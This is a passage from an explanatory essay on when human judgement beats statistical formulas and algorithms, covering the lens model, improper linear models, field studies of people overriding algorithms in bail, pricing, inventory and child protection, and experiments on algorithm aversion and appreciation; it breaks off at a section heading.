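Psychologists explain these results with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in the 1950s. The expert can't see the outcome directly and has to judge it through a "lens" of cues, such as test scores. Researchers fit two formulas to the same cues, each a weighted sum. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the expert will say. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

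*r* = *G*·*Rₑ*·*Rₛ* + *C*·√(1 − *Rₑ*²)·√(1 − *Rₛ*²)

- *r* is the expert's accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgements and outcomes.
- *Rₑ* is how predictable the outcome is, measured as the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- *Rₛ* is the expert's consistency, measured as the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula that imitates them. It is 1 if the expert weights the cues in exactly the same way every time.
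- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the expert gives the cues the right relative weights.
- *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the expert picks up something real that a weighted sum of the cues misses, such as private information or a telling combination of cues.

An expert might use nearly the right weights (*G* = 0.9) but apply them inconsistently (*Rₛ* = 0.7), in a field where the outcome is fairly predictable (*Rₑ* = 0.7). If *C* is 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44. A formula that imitates the expert has the same slightly wrong weights but applies them the same way every time, so *Rₛ* becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The best possible weights would raise it only to 0.70.

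Researchers call this replacement "bootstrapping." A formula that copies an expert can beat the expert, even though building it requires no data on outcomes, because it copies only the expert's general policy. It leaves out influences that have nothing to do with the case, such as a tiring afternoon or the previous applicant.

In this example, the expert could still beat the copy if *C* exceeded 0.37. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found an average *C* of only 0.05. The average was 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them. This suggests that people who gather their own evidence notice relevant things that researchers fail to record, but that these add little on average.

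Across the 259 tasks, accuracy averaged 0.55 for the judges, 0.64 for formulas that imitated them and 0.79 for the best weighted sums. So, unlike in the example, judges lost more from poor weights than from inconsistency. Their weights were much better when there were few cues. *G* averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, as one would expect if people struggle to keep many variables in mind at once. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found that bootstrapping looked even more successful after correction for measurement error.

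One study of bankers seemed to be an exception. Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 of the firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and the formulas that imitated them about 72%. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and rebuilt the formulas, most beat the officers they imitated. Dawes (1979) points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

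### Equal weights and random weights

If consistency were all that mattered, almost any consistent formula would work. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by choosing weights at random, except that each cue had to count in the right direction. Better test scores, for instance, always raised the predicted grade. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of five datasets, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes calls these improper models, because their weights aren't chosen to fit the outcome. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes.

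| Task | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing neurosis or psychosis from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Predicting graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Predicting the same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
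| Predicting how faculty would later rate graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Estimating values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row, and equal weights always did better. Clinical psychologists made the diagnoses and an admissions committee rated the future graduate students, but students, not seasoned experts, made the predictions about grades. The committee's score of 0.19 is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale.

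The lens model equation shows why crude weights work. A weighted sum is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is *G*·*Rₑ*, and bad weights can lower accuracy only by reducing *G*. Suppose two uncorrelated cues are measured on the same scale, and the first deserves twice the weight of the second. Weighting them equally gives a *G* of 0.95, so the formula keeps 95% of the best possible accuracy. Reversing the weights, so that the second cue counts double, still gives a *G* of 0.80. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, the reversed weights give a *G* of 0.93. Statisticians call this a flat maximum, because accuracy changes little as the weights move away from the best ones.

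Adding up several weak cues can also produce a fairly strong prediction. If *n* cues each have a correlation *v* with the outcome and *c* with one another, their equally weighted sum has a correlation with the outcome of

*nv* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*).

For five cues with *v* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, the result is 0.5. An expert who concentrates on the most striking cue in each case loses most of the gain from 0.3 to 0.5.

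Equal weights can even beat fitted ones, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its chance patterns. Dawes puts the threshold for preferring fitted weights at about 15 or 20 cases per cue. Equal weights came out slightly ahead in the data on grades, which covered 90 students and 10 cues, or nine students per cue. Fitted weights did much better in the data on diagnoses, which covered 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score. Formulas with fitted weights also did best overall in the 136 studies.

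### Gathering evidence and combining it

Experts are still needed to choose the cues and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good prediction consists of picking the right cues and then adding them up. Experts are good at picking cues and at coding, which means turning what they see into a rating that a formula can use.

A 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease tested the same doctors on both observing evidence and combining it. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They rated several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But when the researcher, Hillel Einhorn, put the doctors' ratings of the separate features into a formula, it predicted survival time. The doctors had seen the relevant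 signs but combined them badly.

An earlier study of electroshock therapy found something similar with much vaguer evidence. In 1941, Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to the treatment. The scale added up 30 items, many of them impressions that psychiatrists already formed in their daily work, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Grove and Meehl give the results for 343 patients in five outcome groups, from full remission to no improvement. Overall, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, because staff meetings also decided how well each patient had recovered.

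Some evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from fixing the list of factors to consider. In structured professional judgement, a common approach to predicting violence, a tool lists the factors for professionals to rate but leaves the final assessment to them. Palo Alto University reports that such tools were about as accurate as purely actuarial ones. This may be weaker support for people's ability to combine evidence than it seems, because researchers often test these tools by adding up the ratings, which turns the tools into formulas.

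Given this division of skills, an overseer's time is better spent looking for facts the system lacks than reweighing the same evidence. But the old formulas relied on people to gather all the evidence, whereas many AI systems now examine the scan or read the file themselves. People's advantage in gathering evidence may therefore be smaller than it was in Meehl's day.

### Objections

Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that people who select staff or students still seldom use formulas. Many professionals object that they have to decide about a unique person, whereas statistics describe groups. Grove and Meehl answer by imagining that a dictator forces you to play Russian roulette once and offers you two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single bullet and the other with five. You would choose the revolver with one bullet, even though you are unique and will play only once.

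Meehl himself raised a better objection, known as the broken-leg case. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but you learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody should follow the formula now. Each fact like this is too rare to be worth including in a formula, but there are so many kinds that together they could affect a sizable share of cases.

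Grove and Meehl reply with the same arithmetic used to judge whether overrides help. On yes-or-no predictions, experts who were right in most of their disagreements with the formula would be more accurate than it overall. The studies show that experts usually aren't more accurate, so their departures from the formula tend to be mistakes. A hip cast is an unusually good reason for an exception, because anyone can see it and knows what it prevents. A parole board that believes a prisoner has changed can't be sure that he has, or that the change will keep him out of trouble.

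Grove and Meehl acknowledge that the reply does not prove that deliberate exceptions are bad, because experts also disagree with formulas when they weight the cues badly or inconsistently. For example, an expert and a formula might disagree in 100 cases, of which 20 are deliberate exceptions and 80 are slips. If the expert is right in 15 of the exceptions and 32 of the slips, the expert is right in 47 of the 100 cases and the formula wins overall. But the expert was right in three-quarters of the exceptions, so forbidding them would make the expert less accurate. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested teaching experts to follow the formula in general and depart from it only when the reason is very clear. Most experts in these studies made their predictions from scratch, unlike experts who see the formula's answer and may change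 it.

Few individual experts beat the formulas. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed neurosis or psychosis, five beat the formula with equal weights and none beat the one with fitted weights. Only nine of the 43 loan officers beat the ratio of assets to liabilities. A university vice-president told Dawes that the research only proved he had used poor judges, but an organization that wants to rely on its best expert would have to identify that person in advance, from a record of past predictions that few organizations keep.

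Training with feedback has not closed the gap either. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges learned immediately whether each of 861 diagnoses was correct but still did much worse than a simple sum of four test scores. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest why. The judges had plenty of practice and prompt feedback, but the cues were weak, since even the fitted formula reached a correlation of only 0.46.

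The experts usually had more information than the formulas, so they had an advantage in that respect, although other critics think the comparisons were unfair. Publication bias is harder to rule out. Kuncel and colleagues expect that it would tend to favour formulas, but Grove and Meehl say that many of the researchers, including Meehl, had hoped the experts would do better.

Another complaint is that correlations ignore how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes replies that admissions officers need only rank applicants and take the best, and that correlation is a good measure of ranking. That reply doesn't cover decisions such as whether to raise an alarm, where a miss may be far worse than a false alarm. But a formula can allow for this by raising the alarm at a lower score, and nothing in the studies suggests that experts make this trade-off better in their heads.

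Formulas can also go out of date, or fail when a clinic borrows one from a hospital with different patients. Grove and Meehl point out that an expert's experience also comes from past patients, often in another place. A formula that is 20% more accurate than experts at the hospital can lose half of that advantage at the clinic and still be the better choice. A clerk can check its accuracy there by counting its correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred cases. Kuncel and colleagues add that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy when the ideal weights shift, unless a cue starts to predict the opposite outcome, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. This is a good defence of a sum of five test scores, but it doesn't apply to a complex AI model, which may depend on thousands of subtle patterns that can disappear when the population changes.

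Experts did win in a few studies. The formula was ahead in 24 of the 25 samples that Kuncel and colleagues list. The exception is a 1964 study in which faculty ratings of 38 students correlated 0.74 with later achievement, against 0.54 for the formula. Grove and Meehl looked for what their eight exceptions had in common, hoping to find a field in which experts could specialize. They found no such field and concluded that the most likely explanation was a mixture of chance and the experts' extra information. But their search covered only health and human behaviour, and only tasks for which somebody had been able to write down the cues. It did not include the fire commanders whom Klein studied.

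## What happens when people can overrule an algorithm

An overseer usually sees the algorithm's answer before deciding whether to replace it, unlike most of the experts in Meehl's comparisons. The best way to find out how well people make this decision is to track the outcomes of real overrides, as researchers have done in bail courts, an online fashion shop, a chain of car-parts stores and child-protection agencies.

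### The selective-labels problem

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many American judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation first, and are free to ignore both. If a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, the court learns whether that person returned for trial and avoided another arrest. But if the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision, which they want to evaluate, also determines which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

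Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or commit a crime. The algorithm would also have released 80 people, but it would have jailed 10 of those the judge released and released 10 of those the judge jailed. Of the 10 it would have jailed, 3 misbehaved, which leaves 9 who misbehaved among the 70 whom both would release. We don't know how the 10 people the judge jailed would have behaved if released. If none of them would have misbehaved, the algorithm's misconduct rate is 9 in 80, or 11%. If all of them would have, it is 19 in 80, or 24%. The judge's rate is 15%, so we can't tell from court records whether the algorithm would have done better.

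The 10 might not have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. If the researchers assume that the 10 would have behaved the same, they assume that the judge's private information is useless, when they are trying to find out whether it is.

### Sixty-two bail judges

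In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around the problem, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges. It recommended jail in about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to jail. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, slightly more than half of all overrides sent someone to jail, and it isn't known how those defendants would have behaved if released.

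By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so there is a clear standard for evaluating their decisions and comparing them with the algorithm's.

1. **Match the release rate.** Angelova and colleagues compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants with the algorithm set to release the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, but agrees about who is riskier than whom, would get the same result as the algorithm.
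2. **Estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate.** The court assigns judges by shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random, and the judges' caseloads are alike on average. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and hardly any of their outcomes are missing. For each score, the researchers plot the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extend the line through the points to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates how many people would misbehave if the court released everyone below that score.
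3. **Subtract.** The judge's misconduct rate minus the algorithm's, at the same release rate, is the effect of the judge's overrides. Some judges heard few cases, so the researchers also correct for luck.

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by picking the same number of people at random, which means the people they jailed were on average safer than the people they let out. The 70% figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

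The algorithm was not hard to beat. An estimated 13.8% of the defendants it recommended releasing would have misbehaved, compared with 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Among the defendants the judges actually released, the figure was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. But it would have raised the total amount of misconduct, from about 13 to almost 15 in every 100 defendants, because the judges released only 83% of them.

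These estimates depend on the line continuing as expected beyond the data. Without using the random assignment of judges, Angelova and colleagues could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for every possibility beyond that point, the share was at least 87%. They also considered whether the judges had a different goal, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed hearings. The results were similar when they counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society.

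### What the best judges did differently

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, and luck does not explain the differences between judges. A judge whose misconduct rate was one percentage point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. The data are too noisy to reliably identify individual good judges, so to study what the good judges did, the researchers split all the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and those with a better chance of having beaten it.

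The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones did, and the defendants in those cases had similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

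The better and weaker judges differed in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built a formula to imitate each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm also used, much like the bootstrapping formulas that often beat the experts they copy. The two formulas performed almost identically. The weaker judges did worse than their formula, but the better judges beat theirs, so departing from their usual policy improved the better judges' decisions overall.

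The report that judges read before each hearing contained some of the relevant facts. Compared with the better judges, the weaker ones were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose file contained a warning from a court officer, although both facts predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources when setting bail, and less to race.

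The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while those of the better judges hardly changed. The judge had usually not released the person arrested, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Across all judges, the drop in release rates was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white ones. The stricter decisions did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people released.

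The better judges ordered supervision and treatment for drug or alcohol problems more often, which may explain part of their advantage if these measures prevented some misconduct. That would be a real benefit, but it wouldn't show that the judges were good at spotting the algorithm's errors.

Frequent overriding is a bad sign in some settings but not in others. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode test recommendations ended up with worse hires. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

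### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about human judgement. In 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history. The judge then either required cash bail or released the person on a signature, without a deposit.

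Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of showing the score, even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose the judge sees the score in 1,000 cases and doesn't see it in another 1,000. The judge releases 620 people who stay out of trouble in the first group and 600 in the second. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so the judge required cash bail needlessly from about 20 fewer people when shown the score. Researchers can also count how many released people in each group were arrested again, so they know how the score changed both kinds of error.

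In the actual trial, seeing the score made no detectable difference to either. When the judge did not see the score, the decisions differed from its recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

The trial had no group in which the score made the decision alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that the score alone could have produced. The range is narrow enough to be useful because, in most disagreements, the score recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, so what happened after release is known. Following the score alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on substantially more people, with no clear reduction in the number of people released and then arrested again. Decisions by Llama 3, an older open language model, had the same fault.

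Whether the score was worse overall depends on how bad each type of error is. The judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. If the two are equally bad, the data don't show which was better. The score alone was not clearly better at any weighting in the range tested, from a hundredth to a hundred. The data are interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method.

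### Why the two bail studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies treat strictness. Suppose a judge and a score rank 1,000 people identically by risk, but the judge requires bail from the riskiest 200 and the score from the riskiest 300. If 35 of the extra 100 people would be arrested again, the score prevents 35 mistaken releases but adds 65 needless bails, for a net increase of 30 errors. The score is then worse than the judge by the Dane County method, but tied with the judge by the method of Angelova and colleagues, which compares the two at the same release rate. The PSA was stricter than the Dane County judge, so it may have ranked people reasonably well but had its cutoff in the wrong place, which a county can fix by moving the cutoff.

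The studies also define the decision differently. In the mid-Atlantic city, a defendant who paid cash bail and went home counted as released. In Dane County, requiring cash bail counted as the strict decision even if the defendant paid it, because the question was whether bail had been necessary.

The tools may also have differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, and it did almost as well as a modern machine-learning model. Many places use the PSA, and its results depend on how each one applies it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, including a manager who complained that counties in her state calculated PSA scores in different ways. Riley also found that officers sometimes adjust the facts that go into a risk score, or override its recommendation, before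 the judge sees the case, so some of what looks like an algorithm's output is already partly human judgement.

Private information could also explain some of the gap. The mid-Atlantic judges generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, so the judges had little chance to learn anything that the algorithm's designers could not have included. The Dane County judge may have learned more at the hearing, and so had more information to add to the score, but the trial did not measure this.

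Finally, the studies differ in how much they assume to get a precise estimate. Angelova and colleagues get a single estimate for the algorithm by assuming that a trend continues. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume almost nothing beyond what random assignment guarantees, so they get a range, which sometimes includes both possible answers. Their trial can show whether seeing a score helps, which the mid-Atlantic data cannot, because the judges there always saw it.

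### Prices

A retailer can test whether human overrides of an algorithm help by blocking some at random and comparing profits, whereas a court can't jail people at random to test its judges' decisions. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked overrides in this way, with around 700,000 products at Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers.

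Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for each product at 15 possible discounts and chooses the discounts that should maximize profit, within limits such as a maximum price change per week. Category managers, who specialize in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace its choice with a larger discount. They may know about a new trend that has not yet appeared in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm sets a separate discount for each.

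The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers used only the less promising half of the proposed overrides, judged by how the forecast profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. They blocked these overrides for a random selection of product groups, without telling the managers.

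Blocking the half of overrides that were forecast to do worst raised prices by about 30%. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was this large partly because these products had earned little with the overrides in place, and some groups had lost money. Blocking had a 58% smaller benefit for the more promising overrides within this half, so the forecast separated bad overrides from very bad ones.

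The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, this time blocking every override in the treated group whatever its forecast. Managers had changed the price of about 7% of the items. For these items, blocking reduced revenue by 38% and had no statistically significant effect on profit. That average hid two opposite results:

| Overrides in the second experiment | Effect of blocking on revenue | Effect of blocking on profit |
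|---|---|---|
| Less promising half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| More promising half | −51% | −32% |
| All | −38% | −13% (not significant) |

The managers' better overrides were therefore worth keeping. Huelden and colleagues suggest that Zalando use the forecast to block only the overrides it predicts will do badly. They think the good overrides helped because managers went beyond the algorithm's safety limits when they had reason to. Managers also said they sometimes distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked, a motive that laboratory experiments have examined more closely.

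Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Higher prices left more stock unsold, and if Zalando later had to clear it at a loss, the real benefit of blocking overrides was smaller than the benefit measured in the experiments.

### Stock

An American car-parts retailer used an algorithm to flag slow-selling parts for removal from its stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the buyers were right. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

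The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for new products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. New parts have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, so manufacturers know which parts are selling before independent shops do. The buyers talked to those manufacturers all the time. Their overrides reduced profitability overall because most of the parts were older, and the buyers had no such advantage with those.

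In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants changed the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm and left the rest to the algorithm. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The result fits the old finding that people are better at supplying facts than at combining them. Changing only the forecast also spares merchants the optimization, where intuition is poor. But the two trials differed in other ways too, so they don't prove that changing the input is always better than overriding the output.

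Kesavan and colleagues work out in an appendix when such a change improves a forecast. If *ε* is the algorithm's error and *η* is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the new error is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

The adjustment adds its own variance, so it helps only if it tends to offset the error strongly enough that cov(*ε*, *η*) is below −½ var(*η*). A merchant who knows something useful can still make the forecast worse by adjusting too much or too often. In the trial, the adjustments added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

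Forecast accuracy improved greatly for new products but hardly at all for established ones. Almost all the extra profit came from the 20% of products that had earned the most the previous year. The adjustments reduced profit on some lower-earning products, so the company would probably have made even more by asking merchants to adjust fewer forecasts.

### Child protection

Workers on a child-abuse hotline almost always have information that the algorithm lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they hear the caller's account and decide whether the county should investigate. A risk score summarizes hundreds of items from administrative records, such as the family's earlier contact with child services and the adults' criminal history. Workers would struggle to use these records systematically without help, but the records don't include what the caller saw that day.

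The overrides there seem to have been useful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined cases in which the tool had displayed the wrong score, and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. They could sense that a score did not fit the case without redoing the calculation. These wrong scores may be easier to catch than the ordinary errors of a tool that is working as designed, though, because they can plainly contradict what the worker already knows. Riley also notes research suggesting that overrides in child welfare can improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities, in contrast to findings from courts.

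Two randomized trials have tested whether giving staff a score protects children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm in a trial with 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency has investigated a family, so this measure avoids much of the selective-labels problem. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

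These trials are good evidence that people in this job decide better with a score than without one. Neither trial included a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they do not show how much the staff's own judgement added.

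## Why people reject good advice and accept bad advice

Field data show what people did with an algorithm's advice, but rarely why. Psychologists have looked for the reasons in experiments where they know the right answer and control what each participant sees. People reject advice that is better than their own judgement in some of these experiments and accept advice that is plainly wrong in others.

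### Rejecting an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people to play admissions officers at a business school. Participants used eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

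The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results, one made its own forecasts and saw the results, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

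The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for people's own. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

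Seeing the model forecast better than a person did not restore people's trust in it. Across five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a person make forecasts, and the model did better in 83% of cases. Yet these people were among the least likely to choose the model. Among those who had seen it do better, the drop in the share choosing it was statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test for it.

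Unrealistic expectations partly explain why people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves about 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen both sets of forecasts expected 16 and 9. They had good reason to think less of the model, but no reason to switch to their own forecasts, which they still expected to be worse. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one.

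Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain whether people choose the model, though. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the person chose the person.

Another reason may be that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a person can improve, a past mistake matters less. But participants in the admissions task got no feedback during the ten forecasts that counted, so they had no way to improve either.

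### Letting people adjust the forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers a little. Participants forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could use their own forecasts or the model's, and some of those who chose the model could adjust each forecast within a limit. The table shows the results for 816 people.

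| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People seemed to care about having some control but hardly at all about how much they had. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than the group that could not.

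Almost all of that gain probably came from more people using the model, not from the adjustments. In a later experiment with the same task, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who chose to rely on themselves, 18.2 for those who chose the unchanged model and 17.9 for those who chose to adjust it by up to 10. If these errors also applied in the study above, the average error would be 21.5 with 47% using the unchanged model and 19.9 with 70% using the adjustable one. The adjustments could have added about two percentiles of error to the model's forecasts, and the group with the adjustable model would still have done better overall. These estimates are rough because people chose their own method, and the more careful ones may have chosen the model.

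Limiting the number of changes worked less well than limiting their size. In the airline task, 77% of people chose the model when they could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, compared with 47% when they could change none. But their changes were so large that the group was no more accurate.

Control also made people more tolerant of errors. In the later experiment, people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied when they learned how far off the forecasts had been, but people who could adjust them did not. When everyone chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 12% of those who had not.

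Letting people make small adjustments is therefore a good way to get them to use a good model, but a poor form of oversight. Someone who can move a forecast by only two percentiles can't correct one that is wrong by 40. The limit did no harm in the experiment because the participants had no private information, but it might do a lot of harm in a company. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply chains by Fildes and colleagues, which found that experts' large adjustments reduced errors and their small ones were unnecessary. A limit on size would block the adjustments that helped.

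### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. It was the average of many earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm.

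They measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and then moves to 152 has gone 45% of the way to the advice. People moved that far on average when the advice came from "an algorithm", compared with 30% when it came from other people. The gap was similar for predicting the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one person would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

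The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues gave people no information about the algorithm's past performance, and Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw it make mistakes. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without showing past forecasts, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. This difference suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is overconfidence.

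People can also prefer algorithmic advice and still use too little of it. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received the estimate of one randomly chosen person and others received an algorithm's estimate that drew on 314 people. An average of 314 guesses is so much better than a single guess that people should have adopted the algorithm's estimate almost completely, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. Those who received one person's estimate moved 24% of the way, which was closer to the ideal for a single adviser of about 50%.

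Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. The professionals were harder to persuade than the lay people and gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. As a result, they forecast less accurately than the lay people when both groups received algorithmic advice.

This is weak evidence of how much scepticism hurts professionals' accuracy, because it covers only three events and the advice on one of them was bad. That advice gave a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline. Across the three events, the advice scored 0.68 on average, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.5. The professionals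 did worse by ignoring even this advice, so the result reflects how poor their own forecasts were more than how good the algorithm was.

### Does the task decide?

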